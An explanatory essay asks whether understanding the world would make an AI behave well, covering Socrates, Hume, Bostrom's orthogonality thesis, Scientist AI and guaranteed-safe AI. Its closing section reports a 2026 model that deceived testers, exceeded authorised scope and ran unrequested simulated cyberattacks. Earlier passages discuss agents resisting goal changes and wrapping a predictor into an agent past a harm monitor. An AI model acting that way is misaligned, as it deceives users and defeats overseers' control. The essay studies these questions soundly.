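
### The case that knowledge makes people good

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly chooses what they believe to be worse. He says that people who take a small pleasure now and suffer for it later have measured wrongly, because pleasures look larger when they are close, just as objects do. Someone who could measure them correctly would choose correctly. This is close to the claim about AGI, since Socrates attributes bad conduct to seeing things inaccurately.

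Socrates argued that people who know what is best for them will do it, but many smokers know that cigarettes harm them and smoke anyway. Even if he is right, he assumes that people already want what is best for themselves and that knowledge only helps them get it. To explain why a wise person would also treat others well, he needs the further premise, which he defends in the *Gorgias*, that doing wrong is worse for a person than suffering it. That may be true of people, who can feel shame and lose their friends, but an AI might flood a town without losing anything it cares about.

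Another argument starts from *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If moral realism is correct, a system that saw the whole of reality would see these truths too. Some philosophers also hold that nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong without being moved to avoid it. If both views are correct, complete understanding would bring at least some motive to act well.

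### Musk's argument from curiosity

Musk instead bases his argument on curiosity. In April 2023 he announced plans for a truth-seeking AI called TruthGPT, and in July he launched xAI. Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* reports that he wanted to make an AI "maximally curious" instead of explicitly programming morality into it. He expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes him at greater length, including his claim that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". He presented the idea as the best he could come up with for AI safety, not as a proof.

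Musk is betting that curiosity, a fairly simple goal, would happen to protect people. Because curiosity is a goal, he isn't claiming that knowledge alone makes an AI good. The bet has some merit, because a curious AI, unlike one that only wants to count grains of sand, has a reason to preserve things it hasn't studied yet.

However, what is interesting may not be good for people. A war gives a historian more to study than a quiet decade does. An AI that only wanted to learn would also have a reason to run unethical experiments, such as forcing people to smoke.

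Curiosity may also fade. Developers often implement it as a reward for finding things the system predicts badly, and a system with that reward would lose interest in people as it came to understand them. Laplace's intelligence, for which nothing is uncertain, would find nothing interesting. Musk's argument therefore gets weaker as the AI's understanding becomes more complete.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

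In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that reason can tell people how the world is and how to get what they want, but can't make them want anything. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. On his view, learning that a dam is about to burst makes people run only because they want to live.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related claim about AI, that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips or calculating digits of pi.

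The thesis has possible exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns which agents are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. A language model trained on human writing probably starts out much closer to human concerns than an agent picked at random from all possible ones. So even if the thesis is true, an AI that understands the world might still act well, though its understanding wouldn't guarantee it.

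Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can move people to act, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them. It might also be superb at planning but lack whatever ability is needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

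The idea of a planner that can't grasp moral facts is a good objection to the view that intelligence brings goodness. It is a weaker objection to the claim about AGI, because a system that missed the moral facts would not be seeing reality as a whole. The dispute then depends on whether grasping those facts is enough to make an agent act on them. Some people seem to know that what they are doing is wrong and not care. A defender of the claim can say that they don't *fully* understand. But if good conduct is the only evidence of full understanding, the claim is true by definition and useless to a developer, who would have to watch how a system behaves before concluding that it had understood.

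### Goals that change on reflection

Bostrom also explains why an intelligent agent might keep a bad goal. An agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. A planner that wants to flood the town can predict that the town will stay dry if someone rewrites its goal, so it has a reason to resist the change. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it.

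Critics can reply that some goals don't survive accurate understanding. A king who floods the town only to please the river god has no reason to continue once he learns that there is no river god. An agent that prefers barges to fish, fish to farms and farms to barges would pay for one swap after another and end up with what it had at the start, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Parfit's man might stop being indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays if he thought about how little distinguishes them from other days.

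Better understanding probably narrows the range of stable goals, but the goals that remain are not necessarily good. For example, a king who floods a town because he hates its people may have no false belief that better understanding could correct.

Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Today's AI systems are probably more like people in this respect than like the paperclip-making AI he imagines, because developers shape their behaviour through training and nobody can directly inspect the resulting goals. Those goals might get better or worse as the systems learn more.

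### Prediction without goals

If understanding doesn't guarantee good goals, developers could try to build a system that understands the world but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such a system, called *Scientist AI*, as an alternative to AI agents. Its world model produces possible causal explanations for what it has observed, and its inference machine uses these explanations to calculate the probability of an answer to a question.

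Bengio and colleagues argue that to be dangerous, an agent must have intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. Their proposed Scientist AI is intelligent, but its only actions are to report probabilities, and its designers try to prevent it from developing goals.

The system's training data separate what people say from what is true. For example, "The dam is safe" becomes "the operator said on 3 May that the dam is safe", and the system has to infer whether the dam is safe. This should let it learn from human writing without copying people's goals or believing everything they say. Training also never rewards it for what happens in the world after it answers.

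A system without goals can still affect events through its forecasts. For example, predicting that a bank will fail can start a run on it. The 2025 proposal is to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. A later version works out what would happen if each forecast were published. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate code chooses between them using rules that people can inspect. Someone still has to write a rule for choosing a forecast in which the bank stays sound over one in which it fails.

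In July 2026, the nonprofit LawZero, which Bengio helps to lead, published a mathematical safety case for the predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that, under certain assumptions,

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group all the predictors that random initialisation could produce by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

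LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that R is tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause the kind of harm the paper considers. The team expects C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. Neither claim rests on measurements yet, but the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

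The result depends heavily on what counts as dangerous. Suppose a harmful plan has to pass 20 safety checks, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all 20 fail is 10^−40. But if the data support one mistaken belief about how a virus spreads, all 20 could fail together. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it measures danger using the probabilities that the data support, which may be wrong. It also excludes deliberate misuse and larger agents built around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that Scientist AI, like human scientists, isn't guaranteed to reach the moral truth.

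Misuse would be fairly easy without safeguards. The 2025 paper describes how a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding the result back in. As a defence, it proposes a second copy of the system that blocks any answer with an estimated probability of harm above a threshold. People have to define the harms, set the threshold and keep the second copy switched on. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio himself thinks even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

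Scientist AI is at an early stage. The 2026 safety case lists what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. In July 2026, Nvidia donated computing resources for training and testing the main components, according to LawZero (2026). The Logic reports that the immediate aim is to build a guardrail that could be added to other companies' models.

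### Checking actions against a world model

*Guaranteed safe AI* lets a system have goals but requires a check on what it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the model is right, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the dam, the specification might require the town's chance of flooding each year to be less than one in 10,000.

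They argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance, and compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better engineering theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and represent its own uncertainty, but it doesn't have to be complete. Ideally, it would also be open to inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide. An opaque learned simulator is near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited are higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics are higher still. A proof that holds in every possible world, and so needs no world model, ranks above them all.

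They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing the different things people might do and proving that the system is safe in each case. The dam's controller would then have to keep the town dry whether or not the night operator answers an alarm. This avoids many of the difficulties of predicting people, but safety becomes harder to prove as the list grows. If the operator might do anything, including blow up the dam, no gate setting is safe.

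Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model well enough. One of their replies is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. A controller that sets the gates every hour takes 8,760 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe year is 99.1%, but if ε is one in 10,000, it falls to 42%. The reply is correct, but over this many steps the guarantee is only useful if the model is very accurate.

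They also argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan, it must be possible to build a good enough model for safety. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs an accurate model only of the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to rule out every dangerous plan.

A proof can't protect anything that the specification leaves out. The dam's controller could meet its specification and still leave the farms downstream without water. Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" would be hard to define for a chatbot, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. Their most ambitious kind of specification would encode everything people might want in every situation, so writing it would require first answering most of the questions about what good action is.

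By February 2026, fully verified models of open-ended environments were still a goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents formally checkable learned models as a "vision". It cites partial results, including learned models with measurable errors and methods that guarantee a new policy is a safe improvement on the old one.

### Capability and conduct in 2026

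On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. But *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what it had done.

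The UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra, the model that did so well on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed unrequested simulated cyberattacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of runs for the still older GPT-5.5. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised a simulation.

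In some runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that an action was outside the permitted scope, then took it anyway. This looks like a counterexample to Socrates' view that no one knowingly does wrong. But Astra often gave an excuse, such as that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, so Socrates could say that Astra had misjudged the action. A model's written reasoning also may not be the real cause of what it does.

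These cases are good evidence that a more capable model doesn't always behave better, but much weaker evidence about why. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised actions. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and whatever made it more persistent may also have made it more likely to ignore limits. If so, its behaviour got worse because of how OpenAI trained it rather than because it understood more.

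The cases also provide little evidence about a system that understood far more than Astra. Someone who believes that complete understanding brings goodness can point out that Astra's understanding is far from complete. But they can't cite a future model's good behaviour as proof, because its developer will have trained it to behave well. A fairer test would be to give several models the same training in conduct, vary only how accurately they predict the world, and count how often each exceeds its instructions.
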